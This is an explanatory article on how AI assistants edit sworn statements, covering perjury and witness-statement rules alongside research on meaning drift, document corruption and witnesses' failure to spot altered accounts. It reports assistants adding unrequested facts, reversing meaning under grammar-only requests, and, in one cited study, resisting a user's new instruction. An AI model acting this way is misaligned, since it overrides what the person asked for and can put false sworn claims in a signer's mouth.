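# Confirmation and change-tracking when AI assistants edit sworn statements

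## What is a sworn statement, and what does its signer vouch for?

A sworn statement is a written statement of fact, and the law can punish its signer for knowingly including a falsehood. Courts and government agencies rely on these statements for many decisions. The signer is called the declarant or, depending on the document, the "affiant", "deponent" or "witness". Some declarants now ask an AI assistant such as ChatGPT to tidy or strengthen a draft before they sign it. The assistant may improve the grammar, but it may also add a date that the declarant never gave or make a tentative assertion firm. The declarant is still answerable in court for whatever the final text asserts.

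### The common forms

The affidavit is the traditional form of sworn statement. The declarant swears or solemnly affirms the text in front of an official authorized to take oaths, and the official completes the jurat, a closing block that authenticates the document. In England, the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 32*, which governs written evidence in civil cases, requires this official to be independent of the parties and their lawyers. Both the official and the declarant must initial any alteration, and a party needs the court's permission to use an affidavit with an uninitialled alteration. The initials serve as a crude change log (a record of each edit and the declarant's decision on it), but they cover only marks on the finished document and not edits made before it was printed.

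American federal law lets most declarants sign without an official. Section 1746 of title 28, which Congress added in 1976, sets out a formula for an unsworn declaration (U.S. Code, 2011): "I declare under penalty of perjury that the foregoing is true and correct." The declarant then adds "Executed on", the date and a signature. "Certify", "verify" or "state" may replace "declare", and somebody who signs abroad adds "under the laws of the United States of America" after "perjury". Wording that is substantially the same is also acceptable. A declaration in this form has "like force and effect" to an affidavit, except for depositions, oaths of office and oaths that a declarant must take before a specified official other than a notary. A person working alone can therefore turn a chatbot's draft into a document with the force of an oath in a few minutes.

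The English counterpart is the witness statement, which ends with a statement of truth: "I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true." The signer also acknowledges that a false statement made without an honest belief in its truth can lead to proceedings for contempt of court. Under Part 32 of the Civil Procedure Rules, a witness statement contains the evidence that its signer could give orally. At trial it normally stands as the evidence in chief, the account a witness would otherwise give aloud when questioned by their own side. Judges can require the witness to give that account orally instead, but they rarely do in the Business and Property Courts, England's specialist commercial courts, according to the Witness Statement Working Group's *Final Report* (2019). So the witness may say little before cross-examination, and the court usually hears no unedited version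 of the account first. In cross-examination, opposing counsel may ask about any part of the statement.

### Perjury, honest mistakes and unread text

The main federal perjury offence is section 1621 of title 18. According to the Congressional Research Service (2007), a person under oath commits it by wilfully stating or signing, contrary to that oath, a material matter that he does not believe to be true. The oath must have been taken before a competent tribunal or officer, in a case where federal law authorises one. The offence covers official proceedings both in and out of court. Under the U.S. Code, a section 1746 declaration needs no oath, but the declarant still commits perjury by wilfully signing as true "any material matter which he does not believe to be true". In ordinary legal usage, a matter is material if it could influence the decision at hand. The penalty is a fine, up to five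 years in prison, or both (FindLaw, *18 U.S.C. § 1621*).

England achieves a similar result through contempt of court. Under rule 32.14, as published by the Ministry of Justice, a person risks contempt proceedings if they make a false statement in a document that carries a statement of truth, without honestly believing what they said. The rule also covers anyone who "causes" the false statement "to be made", so it can apply to a lawyer or relative who wrote the sentence for someone else to sign.

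Both tests depend on what the signer believes. Suppose a tenant misremembers and declares that the boiler failed on 3 March, and the engineer's log later shows that it failed on 5 March. The statement is false, and it may well be material if a rent refund depends on the date, but the tenant has committed neither perjury nor contempt because they believed it when they signed. Under the American formula, "true and correct", a false statement is likewise perjury only if the signer didn't believe it, even though the words sound like a guarantee of accuracy.

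Now suppose the same tenant asks an assistant to make the draft more persuasive, and the assistant adds the sentence "I telephoned the landlord that evening and he refused to send anyone." The tenant never made that call, but skims the page and signs. A detail in the text that the declarant never gave is an intrusion.

The tenant can argue that he could not wilfully lie in a sentence he did not know was there. This defence has real force against a perjury charge, because the prosecutor must prove wilfulness, and carelessness is not obviously the same thing. It could still fail, because the phrase "does not believe to be true" can on its face describe someone who has no belief about a sentence, as well as someone who thinks it false. The English wording is worse for the tenant, because "without an honest belief in its truth" fairly describes the state of mind of someone who never read the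 sentence. The tenant also knowingly asserted that the contents were true when he had no idea what some of them were.

The tenant is probably more likely to be harmed by the landlord's lawyer's questions than by prosecution. If the lawyer obtains the phone records and asks about the call, the tenant can either disown the sentence and lose credibility on the rest of the statement, or defend it and knowingly lie under oath. English procedure guards against unread text when a declarant is unable to read or sign an affidavit. The official must certify that he read it aloud and that the declarant appeared to understand it. Without that certificate, the Ministry of Justice rules bar the affidavit's use unless the court is satisfied on both points. The rules don't require this certificate when a declarant is able to read the affidavit but doesn't.

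### Personal knowledge and the witness's own words

A declarant also vouches for how they know what they state. A court needs this to weigh the evidence, because people can honestly believe things on poor grounds. "The brakes had failed" and "the mechanic told me that the brakes had failed" are different evidence, even if both are true. Practice Direction 32 therefore requires affidavits and witness statements to indicate which parts come from the declarant's own knowledge and which are matters of information or belief, and to give the source of the latter.

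Practice Direction 57AC is stricter. It applies to trial witness statements signed on or after 6 April 2021 in the Business and Property Courts, but not to affidavits. Under the Ministry of Justice's published text, a statement may set out only facts of which the witness has personal knowledge: what they saw, heard or otherwise sensed, or what went on in their own mind, such as why they took a decision. It may also include, within limits, what other people told them. On important disputed facts, the witness should state, if practicable, how well they remember and whether documents have refreshed their memory. An editor who deletes "as far as I recall" to tighten a paragraph therefore removes information the court wants.

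Both practice directions require the statement to be in the witness's own words, if practicable. Under 57AC, the witness also signs a confirmation that the statement contains "only my personal knowledge and recollection, in my own words", and that nobody asked or encouraged them to include anything that is not their own account. These requirements reflect a view that memory changes and can be influenced without the person noticing. The guidance therefore calls for as few drafts as practicable, because repeatedly revisiting a draft "may corrupt rather than improve recollection". An AI assistant makes it easy to keep revising because it can produce a new version in seconds. A witness can also lose the court's trust if the text is polished. Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* reports that in *Godwin v. Godwin* (April 2026), the High Court could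 not be sure that statements tidied with ChatGPT were in the witnesses' own words.

Under 57AC, a lawyer may take the lead in drafting, but the content should not go beyond the notes of what the witness said. A lawyer who wants more detail should ask a non-leading question (one that does not suggest its answer) and let the witness reply in their own words, rather than propose content for the witness to approve, amend or reject. The guidance for parties without lawyers is that nobody should suggest to a witness what factual account they might wish to give. A chatbot that fills a gap with a plausible detail and waits for the user to accept it does very nearly what lawyers are warned against. On this view, the declarant's later approval does not fully cure the problem, because the suggestion may have prompted that approval. Courts can strike out a statement that breaks these rules, order a new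 draft, or make the witness give the evidence orally.

### What lawyers may write for a witness

American legal ethics gives the drafter more room. In its December 1979 Opinion 79, the District of Columbia Bar's ethics committee held that a lawyer "may properly suggest language as well as the substance of testimony", as long as the lawyer neither knows nor ought to know that the testimony is false or misleading. The committee quoted that holding in its 1993 *Ethics Opinion 234*. Opinion 79 interprets a professional code that the District replaced in 1991. The D.C. Bar cautions that later amendments may have changed how much weight such old opinions carry, but its ethics counsel still relied on this one two decades later.

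Erika Stillabower, writing in the magazine Washington Lawyer (2014), tested the holding on a hypothetical eyewitness to a car crash. The witness gives a solid account of what she saw but credits her excellent memory to the alignment of the planets. Stillabower concluded that the lawyer may ask her to leave out astrology, and may suggest wording for her answers to hostile questions about it, because the omission does not affect the truth of her testimony about the crash.

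The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 508, *The Ethics of Witness Preparation* (2023), gives similar guidance in more detail. Lawyers may suggest words that make a witness's meaning clear, use documents to refresh the witness's memory, remind the witness of the oath, and tell the witness not to guess. They may explain that "I do not recall" can be a truthful answer. They may not say "the less you recall the better", which amounts to encouraging a lie, and they may never counsel or assist false testimony. The association acknowledges that, outside extreme cases, no authority has settled how far a lawyer may script otherwise truthful testimony.

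The closest case to an AI edit is *Resolution Trust Corp. v. Bright*, decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit in 1993. Two lawyers drafted an affidavit for a witness named Erhart about events at a company called Bright Banc, and included statements they had not discussed with her. Erhart corrected the draft by hand. The lawyers argued for their own version of certain events, but she refused to alter her corrections. They typed her changes into a new draft, she made a few more, and she read and signed the third version. A trial judge disbarred both lawyers. The appeals court found that this was an abuse of discretion, as the American Bar Association recounts, because there was no evidence of bad faith or false testimony and because the lawyers had told Erhart to read the affidavit carefully before signing. The court wrote that putting undiscussed statements into a draft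 is not automatically bad faith, and it quoted that passage again in 2024, according to the citation list in Syfert's *Resolution Trust Corp., in Its Corp. Capacity v. H.R. "Bum" Bright* (1993).

*Bright* should not be read as permission for software to do the same. The affidavit came out right because Erhart read every draft and stubbornly corrected it, and because the people she was correcting had a professional duty not to help her swear to something false. A declarant working alone with a chatbot may have no one with that duty involved, and may read less closely than Erhart did.

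### Substantive changes and wording changes

A claim is a single assertion of fact that the declarant can confirm or deny on its own. An edit is a substantive change if it adds, removes or alters a claim, including how sure the declarant is of it or how they know it. A wording change leaves every claim as it was.

| Draft | After the edit | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| I seen him leave. | I saw him leave. | Wording |
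| He left around nine. | He left at 9 p.m. | Substantive: more exact than the declarant was |
| I think the light was red. | The light was red. | Substantive: the doubt has gone |
| My sister told me that he quit. | He quit. | Substantive: the source has gone |
| I shouted at him and he pushed me. | He pushed me. | Substantive: a fact has gone |

A substantive change can be proper. Stillabower's astrology cut is substantive because the jury no longer learns why the witness trusts her memory, yet a lawyer may ask for it. The declarant needs to know about the change and decide whether to make it. The line between style and substance is also sometimes unclear. Changing "hit the gate" to "smashed into the gate" looks stylistic, but it implies force.

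A wording change doesn't automatically satisfy the own-words rule either. In *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, distinguishes correcting spelling and grammar from generating content. It counts "rephrasing" as generation, along with strengthening and diluting. By that standard, an assistant that rephrases a statement could go too far even if it leaves every fact intact.

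Four safeguards are meant to keep these decisions with the declarant. The assistant can show the text before and after each substantive change, so that the declarant can accept or refuse it. Where the draft lacks a detail, it can leave a placeholder such as "[date of the call?]" instead of guessing. It can ask the declarant to confirm, line by line, whether each claim is true and whether they know it first-hand. And it can remind the declarant of the penalty for perjury before they sign, though whether such warnings change what people write is an empirical question.

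## What do AI assistants change when asked only to edit?

Suppose a tenant suing over a cold flat has written three sentences for a declaration: "In the winter the heat was out a lot. I told the manager a few times. My son got sick." The tenant asks an AI assistant to make this stronger, and it returns: "Throughout December and January the landlord wilfully refused to provide heat despite my repeated written complaints, causing my son's pneumonia." Later sections reuse this invented example.

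The new sentence sounds like something a lawyer would file. It also contains eight substantive changes.

| What changed | Draft | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | "In the winter" | "December and January" |
| Continuity | "out a lot" | "Throughout" |
| Frequency | "a few times" | "repeated" |
| Form of the complaints | "I told" | "written" |
| Who heard them | "the manager" | No mention of the manager |
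| Motive | The heat "was out" | The landlord "wilfully refused" |
| Cause | The son got sick; no cause given | "causing" |
| Diagnosis | "sick" | "pneumonia" |

"Repeated" is a slanted but defensible summary of "a few times". "Written" is much more dangerous, because the landlord's lawyer will ask for the letters, and a tenant who only spoke to the manager has none. "Wilfully refused" is a claim about the landlord's state of mind that the draft doesn't support, since the boiler may have broken and the landlord may have been waiting for a part. A parent usually learns of pneumonia from a doctor, so the statement would need to give the source of even a correct diagnosis. The omission of the manager is probably the easiest change to miss on rereading, because there is no new word to notice, but the manager is the person best placed to confirm that the tenant complained at all.

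The assistant had only three sentences to work from, so the details it added were guesses. A few might be true (perhaps the tenant did send letters and a doctor did diagnose pneumonia), but the tenant would still need to check them before signing.

### Grammar edits that change the meaning

The tenant asked for a stronger text and got one, but someone who asks only for better grammar might expect every fact to survive. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026) tested this expectation, starting with 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each student drafted an opinion piece for or against self-driving cars, received comments from a human expert, and revised the draft. The essays therefore show how writers change their own text without AI.

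The researchers gave the same first drafts to three large language models, the kind of software behind AI assistants: GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The five kinds of instruction were to revise the essay generally, make minimal edits, revise it for grammar, complete it from its first paragraph, and expand it.

The researchers measured changes in meaning with embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Treating each list as a point in space, the distance between a draft and its revision gives a rough measure of how far the meaning moved. The students' own revisions moved short distances in many directions. The models' revisions generally moved further and mostly in the same direction, into an area where no student's essay had been. Completing and expanding the essays produced the largest shifts.

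Under the "minimal" instruction, the models also cut pronouns in the essays by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%, while the students' revisions typically changed any word class by less than 5%. These changes mostly make an opinion piece more impersonal, but pronouns in a sworn statement are often evidence of how the declarant knows something, as in "I saw" or "she told me."

In a grammar edit, Claude Haiku changed the meaning of a student's passage. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". Haiku changed the first phrase to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison, and dropped "perhaps" from the second. It kept the conclusion that America is not ready, which no longer follows from the reason given. It also added a claim that the tension would last until production costs came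 down. In an affidavit, edits like these would reverse an observation, remove a doubt and insert a new fact.

Abdulhai and colleagues write that the models frequently changed the writer's conclusion, but they support this with examples rather than a count of altered claims. Embedding distance can't be used to count them, because deleting a single "not" may reverse an essay's meaning while barely changing its embedding. A thorough change of style can also move the embedding some way even if every claim stays intact.

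The wording of the instructions also matters. The "minimal" prompt told the models to "rewrite this essay" at a similar length, which is more than most people would consider a minimal edit. On one of the study's two embedding measures, it shifted essays roughly five to nine times as far as the grammar prompt did for the Gemini and GPT models. The main results also come from runs in which the model received an expert's comments along with the draft, and those comments covered claims and evidence as well as surface errors. The researchers expected the comments to restrain the models, but for grammar edits the comments seem to have led to larger changes. Without them, the average shift on the other embedding measure fell from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A request only to fix the grammar is therefore considerably safer than the paper's summary suggests.

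Even if bad edits are rare on average, a single one can put false material in a legal brief, as happened to an American lawyer in *Green Building Initiative v. Green Globe International*. *Hallucinated Citations Created When Using Generative AI*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces much of his declaration to the court. He had researched a reply brief on Westlaw, a legal database, and then pasted parts of the draft into Microsoft's Copilot. He wanted to fix the grammar, spelling and badly phrased sentences, and he asked Copilot to improve the writing. He pasted the revised text back into the brief without reviewing it carefully, and two of its citations turned out to be invented.

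The lawyer knew that AI systems make up legal authorities. His firm had a strict policy against using generative AI for research or drafting, and he declared that he had never intentionally done so beyond trying out Westlaw's tool. He said he hadn't expected the problem to arise in editing. His explanation of his own mistake deserves some caution, but The Volokh Conspiracy found it plausible because invented material can appear when a model writes or revises a text. The blog advises lawyers to finish any AI editing before the final check of citations and substance. The court imposed no formal sanctions after counsel agreed to remedies that included reimbursing fees, further training and a $5,000 donation to legal aid.

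Anyone with access to a legal database could discover that the lawyer's citation was false. An invented fact in a declaration is harder to catch, because no database records whether the tenant complained to the manager in writing or spoke to the manager in the hallway. The error may survive until someone cross-examines the tenant about it.

### Errors that build up over repeated edits

People seldom stop after one revision. The tenant might ask for a shorter version, then a more formal one, then one in chronological order, and each request gives the assistant another chance to alter a fact. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how such errors accumulate. They built a test, DELEGATE-52, covering documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes, fiction and computer code.

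Their method relies on edits that can be undone. In one task, a model splits a non-profit's ledger into files by type of expense, then merges them back into a single chronological ledger in a new session. A perfect editor would end up with the original document, so any difference in content is an error, and the researchers don't need a reference answer to compare against. They chained ten of these round trips, making 20 edits in all.

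Each field's scoring program ignores harmless differences. If a recipe's 200 g of butter becomes 0.2 kg, the score stays the same, but if it becomes 800 g, the score falls sharply. This is close to the distinction between wording and substantive changes, and it means the scores reflect factual changes better than embedding distances do.

The researchers tested 19 models:

- **OpenAI:** GPT 5.4, 5.2, 5.1 and 5, the Chat, Mini and Nano versions of GPT 5, the older GPT 4.1 and 4o, o3, o1, and GPT OSS 120B
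- **Anthropic:** Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet
- **Google:** Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash
- **Others:** Mistral Large 3, xAI's Grok 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5

The table gives scores out of 100 for the three best models and for GPT 4o, the oldest of OpenAI's general chat models in the test. The last column gives the share of runs with at least one serious failure, meaning a drop of 10 points or more in a single round trip.

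| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a serious failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

By the end, the three best models had corrupted about 25% of the content on average, and the average for all 19 was about 50%. Models often completed several round trips almost perfectly and then lost 10 to 30 points in a single one. These serious failures account for about 80% of the total loss, so a declarant who finds the first two or three revisions clean has little reason to trust the next one. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly introduced errors into content they kept.

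GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 after 20 edits on documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but only 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Removing irrelevant documents from the prompt raised its final score on the standard test from 71.5 to 77.8. Most personal declarations are short, which helps, but a tenant who also uploads the lease and a year of emails loses some of that advantage.

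DELEGATE-52 does not show that an assistant would corrupt a quarter of an affidavit, because it tests heavy restructuring. Laban and colleagues found that models had much more difficulty with splitting, merging and classifying than with local changes to a text. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (May 2026) describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps. It adds that commercial products can reduce such errors with verification and specialised tools. The simple tools the researchers tried, which let models read and write files and run code, made the scores slightly worse.

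The published scores also only cover models up to early 2026, and the leading developers have released stronger ones since. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7 to 71.5 on this test in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4, so the newest models probably lose less. But even a small loss matters in a sworn statement, where one wrong date can discredit a witness.

Earlier remarks in a long conversation can also distort a text. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested six models on chats in which a user's new instruction conflicted with what the same user had said before. Some models resisted delivering what the user had asked for, while others delivered a text but altered its content. In a related experiment with human participants, the instruction was to cancel, but the assistant's letter asked for a suspension. Yang designed these conversations to create a conflict, so they don't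 show how often ordinary editing goes wrong, but they point to a plausible source of intrusions. If the tenant had complained to the assistant a week earlier that the landlord was "probably doing it on purpose", the assistant might have taken "wilfully" from that remark and dropped the "probably".

### Police officers alter statements too

A fair standard for AI assistants is how human editors actually perform. Police officers have long written statements for witnesses to sign, and *From Verbal Account to Written Evidence* (Milne, Nunan and colleagues, 2022) examined how faithful those statements are. The study used recordings of 15 real interviews with witnesses and victims in the United Kingdom, mostly about thefts, and compared the transcripts with the officers' handwritten statements, detail by detail.

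All 15 statements contained errors, and 13 contained intrusions, although every witness had signed their statement as an accurate record. The published counts add up to 252 intrusions among 3,572 coded details, or about 7%, but a single statement accounts for 105 of the intrusions. Omissions were even more common. In the worst case, the officer left out about half of the coded details.

Many of the changes look like the tenant's. One witness said "few of the lads", and the officer wrote "gang of youths". Another said that one of the group was carrying a television, which became "They were carrying TV." An officer also left out a witness's remark that they "didn't actually see any damage". The most troubling addition may be "There were no obstructions to my view", which no witness had mentioned and which makes the identification look more reliable. In another case, a witness who couldn't hear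 what people were saying signed a statement claiming to recall the conversation.

Milne and colleagues suggest several causes. Officers have to listen, think of questions and take notes at the same time, so they forget things and fill gaps from their expectations of how such a crime usually goes. They may attribute a detail from another witness to this one. They may also have a fixed idea of what a "good statement" looks like and edit the account to fit it. The study can't separate these causes, and 15 cases from two police forces are too few for a reliable national rate.

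These figures also don't show whether an AI assistant does better or worse than an officer, because the officers turned a spoken interview into a written statement, while the assistants in the other studies had the full text. Having the text should make accidental omissions less likely, since an assistant doesn't have to remember what somebody said, but it doesn't prevent additions that make a statement look more like a good one. The officer had at least heard the witness speak, and could have asked about the view before writing that it was clear.

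### Why a request for strength adds facts

A statement of fact becomes stronger mainly through better information. Courts are more impressed by exact dates than by "in the winter", by letters than by remembered conversations, and by a doctor's diagnosis than by "sick". An editor who may change only the wording can do little to strengthen the statement. Changing "The heat was out a lot" to "the heating often failed" makes it tidier but hardly more persuasive. So the tenant has asked for something the draft doesn't contain. An assistant can ask which months were cold and whether any complaint was in writing, or leave placeholders for those details. If it instead writes a finished paragraph straight away, most of the added strength has to come from guesses.

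A language model bases its guesses on patterns in the text it has learned from. Lawyers' filings are full of dates, written notice, wilful conduct and resulting harm, because lawyers often need those things to win. "Repeated written complaints" is therefore a likely phrase in such a document, whether or not this tenant ever wrote one. The officers' idea of a good statement may have worked in much the same way. This is why the Civil Justice Council's decision to count "strengthening" as generating content makes good sense.

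Training may add to the problem. Developers tune their assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the answers they prefer more likely. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that this pushes models towards text that most readers find convincing, and that nothing in the process protects what a particular writer meant. This would fit their finding that the models made essays both more emotional and more analytical, but they did not test the explanation.

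Their experiment gives this idea some indirect support. In it, 100 people wrote essays about whether money leads to happiness. Those who relied heavily on an AI model rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than people who wrote alone did, yet they were about equally satisfied. If people are satisfied with text that doesn't sound like them, their ratings will do little to discourage it. Factual additions are even harder for raters to penalise. A rater comparing two versions of the tenant's statement can't know that the letters don't exist, and the version with letters looks better.

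## Do people notice when their own statement has been altered?

The tenant, unlike an outside rater, can know that the letters don't exist. Any safeguard that relies on the declarant's review assumes that people will spot a false detail when they reread their own account. Psychologists have tested this assumption by secretly altering witnesses' accounts and handing them back. Witnesses caught most of the changes when they reread a typed account within two days, but far fewer after a month. Some who missed a change later remembered the altered detail as something they had seen.

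### Changed details in typed statements

*Witnesses' failure to detect covert manipulations in their written statements* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2017) reports the experiments closest to a typed declaration. The three experiments tested 101 people, nearly all students, and differed mainly in the delay before participants saw their statements again.

Each participant watched a film of under three minutes. In it, a woman walks to a bus stop with two friends, who then ride away on their bicycles. A man waiting there invites her for a drink, and when she refuses, he grabs her and pushes her into the bus stop. She runs into a park, where he catches up with her. Participants then typed an account of the film, which they saved and printed. They had no time limit and were told not to guess.

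An experimenter later secretly opened the file and changed up to four details that the participant had reported. A friend's brown hair became red, the victim's fuller figure became normal, the attacker now pushed her to the ground, and the setting became a parking lot. In the one-month experiment, the researchers replaced the parking lot change with one in which the friends walked away with their bikes instead of riding them.

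Participants then read the altered statement and answered questions about ten details, including the false ones. For example, the experimenter would mention that the statement described the victim's weight as normal, and ask for an estimate in kilograms. Any correct objection counted as a detection, even a remark that she was a bit overweight. Afterwards, the researchers told participants in a questionnaire that they had altered some people's statements, and asked whether theirs was one of them and what had changed.

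| Delay | Details changed | Caught during reading or interview | Caught only on the questionnaire | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 82 | 74.4% | 14.6% | 89.0% |
| 48 hours | 108 | 75.0% | 13.0% | 88.0% |
| One month | 78 | 37.2% | 16.7% | 53.8% |

The 74.4%, 75.0% and 37.2% figures are the better guide for declarants, who would normally get no hint of tampering after signing. Even these probably overstate how much a declarant would notice, because the interviewer drew attention to every altered detail. Participants still missed about a quarter of the changes within half an hour of typing the original.

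Some changes were much easier to miss than others. After a month, participants caught the switch from riding to walking only 10% of the time, even though 80% of people in a pilot study had mentioned how the friends left. The questionnaire didn't help. Participants objected to the victim's changed figure only about half the time at every delay. They caught the push to the ground 88% of the time at the two shorter delays, but only 52% of the time after a month. Sagana and colleagues treat these differences as exploratory, since each rests on a few dozen changes at most.

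The participants had originally reported at least 97% of these details correctly, so most of the changes they missed were to things they had got right. Across all three experiments they wrongly suspected only 23 unaltered details, so a declarant who says that a sentence looks wrong is probably right.

### Added details and statements read aloud

Sagana and colleagues changed details but never added any, whereas the tenant's assistant invented letters and a diagnosis. Van Bergen and colleagues tested additions in *Memory distrust and acceptance of misinformation* (2010). They showed 80 people from the community footage of an armed robbery and, about half an hour later, asked them to describe it. After one day or two weeks, participants saw their own statements with five false details added. According to Sagana and colleagues, participants detected 55.0% of the additions after a day and 27.5%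 after two weeks.

These rates are lower than those for the typed statements, but the additions may not be the reason, because the participants were a different group and were checking a transcript instead of something they had typed. Additions may still be harder to catch. Someone who typed "rode" may remember doing so, but someone who never mentioned a letter has no earlier wording to compare with the new sentence.

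People who distrusted their own memory accepted more of the false details. This is worrying because declarants who turn to an assistant when they are unsure of their account may take a confidently worded sentence as a correction.

How people review a statement also affects how many changes they notice. Christianson, Engelberg and Gustafson (2007) made six changes to each witness's account of a mock crime while typing it up, then asked the witness to check it for mistakes. Sagana and colleagues report that witnesses who read the statement aloud themselves caught 71.6% of the changes, while those who listened to the experimenter read it caught 15%. A listener can't easily pause or go back, and may be reluctant to interrupt.

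The result casts doubt on the English safeguard of reading an affidavit aloud to a declarant who can't read it, because a person can understand every sentence and still not notice that one is new. The same problem could arise when a declarant has a phone read out an edited draft.

### Judging where a memory came from

Psychologists explain many of these failures by source monitoring, the process of judging where a memory came from. A memory doesn't come with a record of its origin, so people have to infer it from clues. In describing the theory, *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) lists clues such as sights and sounds, time and place, feelings, and traces of the mental effort of producing an idea. When these clues are weak, people rely on how familiar something feels or how easily they can take it in.

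Suppose the tenant reads "I wrote to the landlord in December." If he had written a letter, he might remember sitting at the kitchen table, searching for an envelope and feeling irritated as he wrote. But the sentence reads smoothly and feels roughly right because he did complain that winter, so he may accept it without trying to remember a letter.

The clues fade with time, which fits the poor detection after a month. Sagana and colleagues suspect that faulty judgement may matter more than forgetting, because people in earlier experiments could often recall their original choice even after someone had switched it. Their own experiments can't show which matters more.

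People also make mistakes about where an idea came from when they know that they are using AI. Zindulka and colleagues asked 184 people to think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then to write a sentence about each solution. Participants did each step alone or with a chatbot. A week later, they had to say whether each idea was their own or came with AI support.

| Who produced the idea | Who worded it | Idea's source correctly recalled |
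|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| Participant | Participant with AI | 64.0% |
| Participant with AI | Participant | 37.7% |
| Participant with AI | Participant with AI | 79.3% |

People who put an AI-supported idea into their own words identified its source less accurately than the 50% expected from guessing, mostly claiming the idea as theirs. A declarant who rephrases a fact from a chatbot, perhaps to satisfy the own-words rule, could therefore find its origin harder to remember. Participants also overestimated how accurately they had identified the sources. However, the experiment involved ideas for solving problems, not facts about past events. The tenant may still know whether he posted a letter, even if he forgets who first suggested the sentence.

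### When a missed change becomes a memory

Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017) tested whether missing a change to their own answers affects what people later remember, in *Self-delivered misinformation*. They showed a four-minute film of a kidnapping to 54 volunteers, mainly students. Participants then marked how far they agreed with statements such as "The older man wears glasses". An experimenter used hidden stickers to switch three of each participant's answers, for instance from disagreement to agreement. A second experimenter went through the answers with the participant, asking them to describe and justify each one.

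Participants corrected 61% of the altered answers and accepted 39%, and 72% of participants accepted at least one. The accepted changes were smaller on average than the corrected ones. Only eight participants suspected tampering. Others who made corrections blamed themselves for misreading a statement or marking the wrong end of the scale. A declarant may likewise mistake an assistant's error for their own typo and correct it without checking the rest of the page.

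Participants then answered a new set of questions about the film. When they had accepted an altered answer, their new answer moved towards the alteration 68% of the time, whereas only 19% of unaltered answers changed at all. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect. People are more likely to accept a false answer when their memory is weak, and weak memories produce inconsistent answers anyway. The researchers also counted a move to "don't know" as a move towards the alteration. Participants had defended the false answers only minutes earlier and may also have wanted to stay consistent, although most had been willing to make corrections.

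In *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory*, Cochran (2015) avoided the problem of weak memories by choosing the altered answers at random and analysing all of them, whether or not participants had noticed. The analysis covered 165 students who watched a slideshow of a wallet theft online and answered ten questions on 15-point scales. They then saw their answers with three shifted by four points. A student who had put the thief's height at five feet ten would see six feet or five feet eight. Half the students were told that the answers came from another participant.

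When the students answered the questions again, they changed 61% of the altered answers and about 41% of the others. Of the changes to altered answers, 81.5% moved toward the false version, while changes to the other answers showed no pattern. The average shift was only about one point, or half an inch in the thief's height. The effect was at least as strong when students thought the answers were someone else's, so a person's own statement may not influence their memory more than another person's would.

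*Memory blindness* (Cochran, Greenspan, Bogart and Loftus, 2016) reports an experiment in which witnesses picked a suspect from a lineup and later saw a false record of their choice. Most failed to notice. According to Stille and colleagues, 54% of those who missed the switch chose a different person the next time, and 57% of these new choices matched the false record. About three in ten of those who missed the switch therefore went on to choose the person in the false record.

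Perjury law offers little protection against this kind of error. If the tenant signs in March without noticing the letters the assistant invented, and sincerely remembers them by the trial in October, he can repeat the claim in court without lying. Cross-examination may also be less effective, because he isn't hiding anything.

### From secret changes to an AI edit

The experimenters hid their changes, whereas people who ask an assistant for an edit know that the text will change, which should make them more careful. But knowing that something may be wrong doesn't show a reader where to look. Christianson's witnesses also knew that they were looking for mistakes, and the listeners still missed 85% of them.

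The timing of an AI edit usually helps the declarant, because the tenant can read the new version within seconds, while he still remembers what he typed. But the winter he is describing may be a year in the past. In the experiments with typed statements, people wrote about a film they had just seen, so the delay affected their memory of both the film and the statement. The experiments therefore don't measure how well people catch errors in a fresh draft about old events. If the tenant leaves the edited draft for a month before signing, he will have a weaker memory of both the winter and what he originally typed.

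An AI edit can also change far more than four details. Pena, Klemfuss and colleagues (2017), in *The Effects of Exposure to Differing Amounts of Misinformation*, showed 127 students a film of a theft and then a 40-sentence account of it, supposedly by another participant, with 8, 20 or 32 false sentences. On questions about the false details, students gave the false answer 19%, 26% and 30% of the time, or roughly one and a half, five and ten false answers per person. Students who saw more errors also trusted the account less, and this scepticism gave them some protection. A declarant may therefore be more wary of an edit with many errors than of one with only a few.

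AI rewrites also differ from the experiments with typed statements because they change the style of the whole text. In those experiments, a false detail sat among sentences that the participant had written. An invented sentence no longer stands out when every sentence sounds unfamiliar. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that asking a model to preserve the writer's voice was less effective at protecting features that models tend to remove, such as contractions and the first person. Smooth prose may also lead people to read quickly, and Tousignant, Hall and Loftus (1986) found that people who naturally read more slowly were more likely to notice conflicts with their memory.

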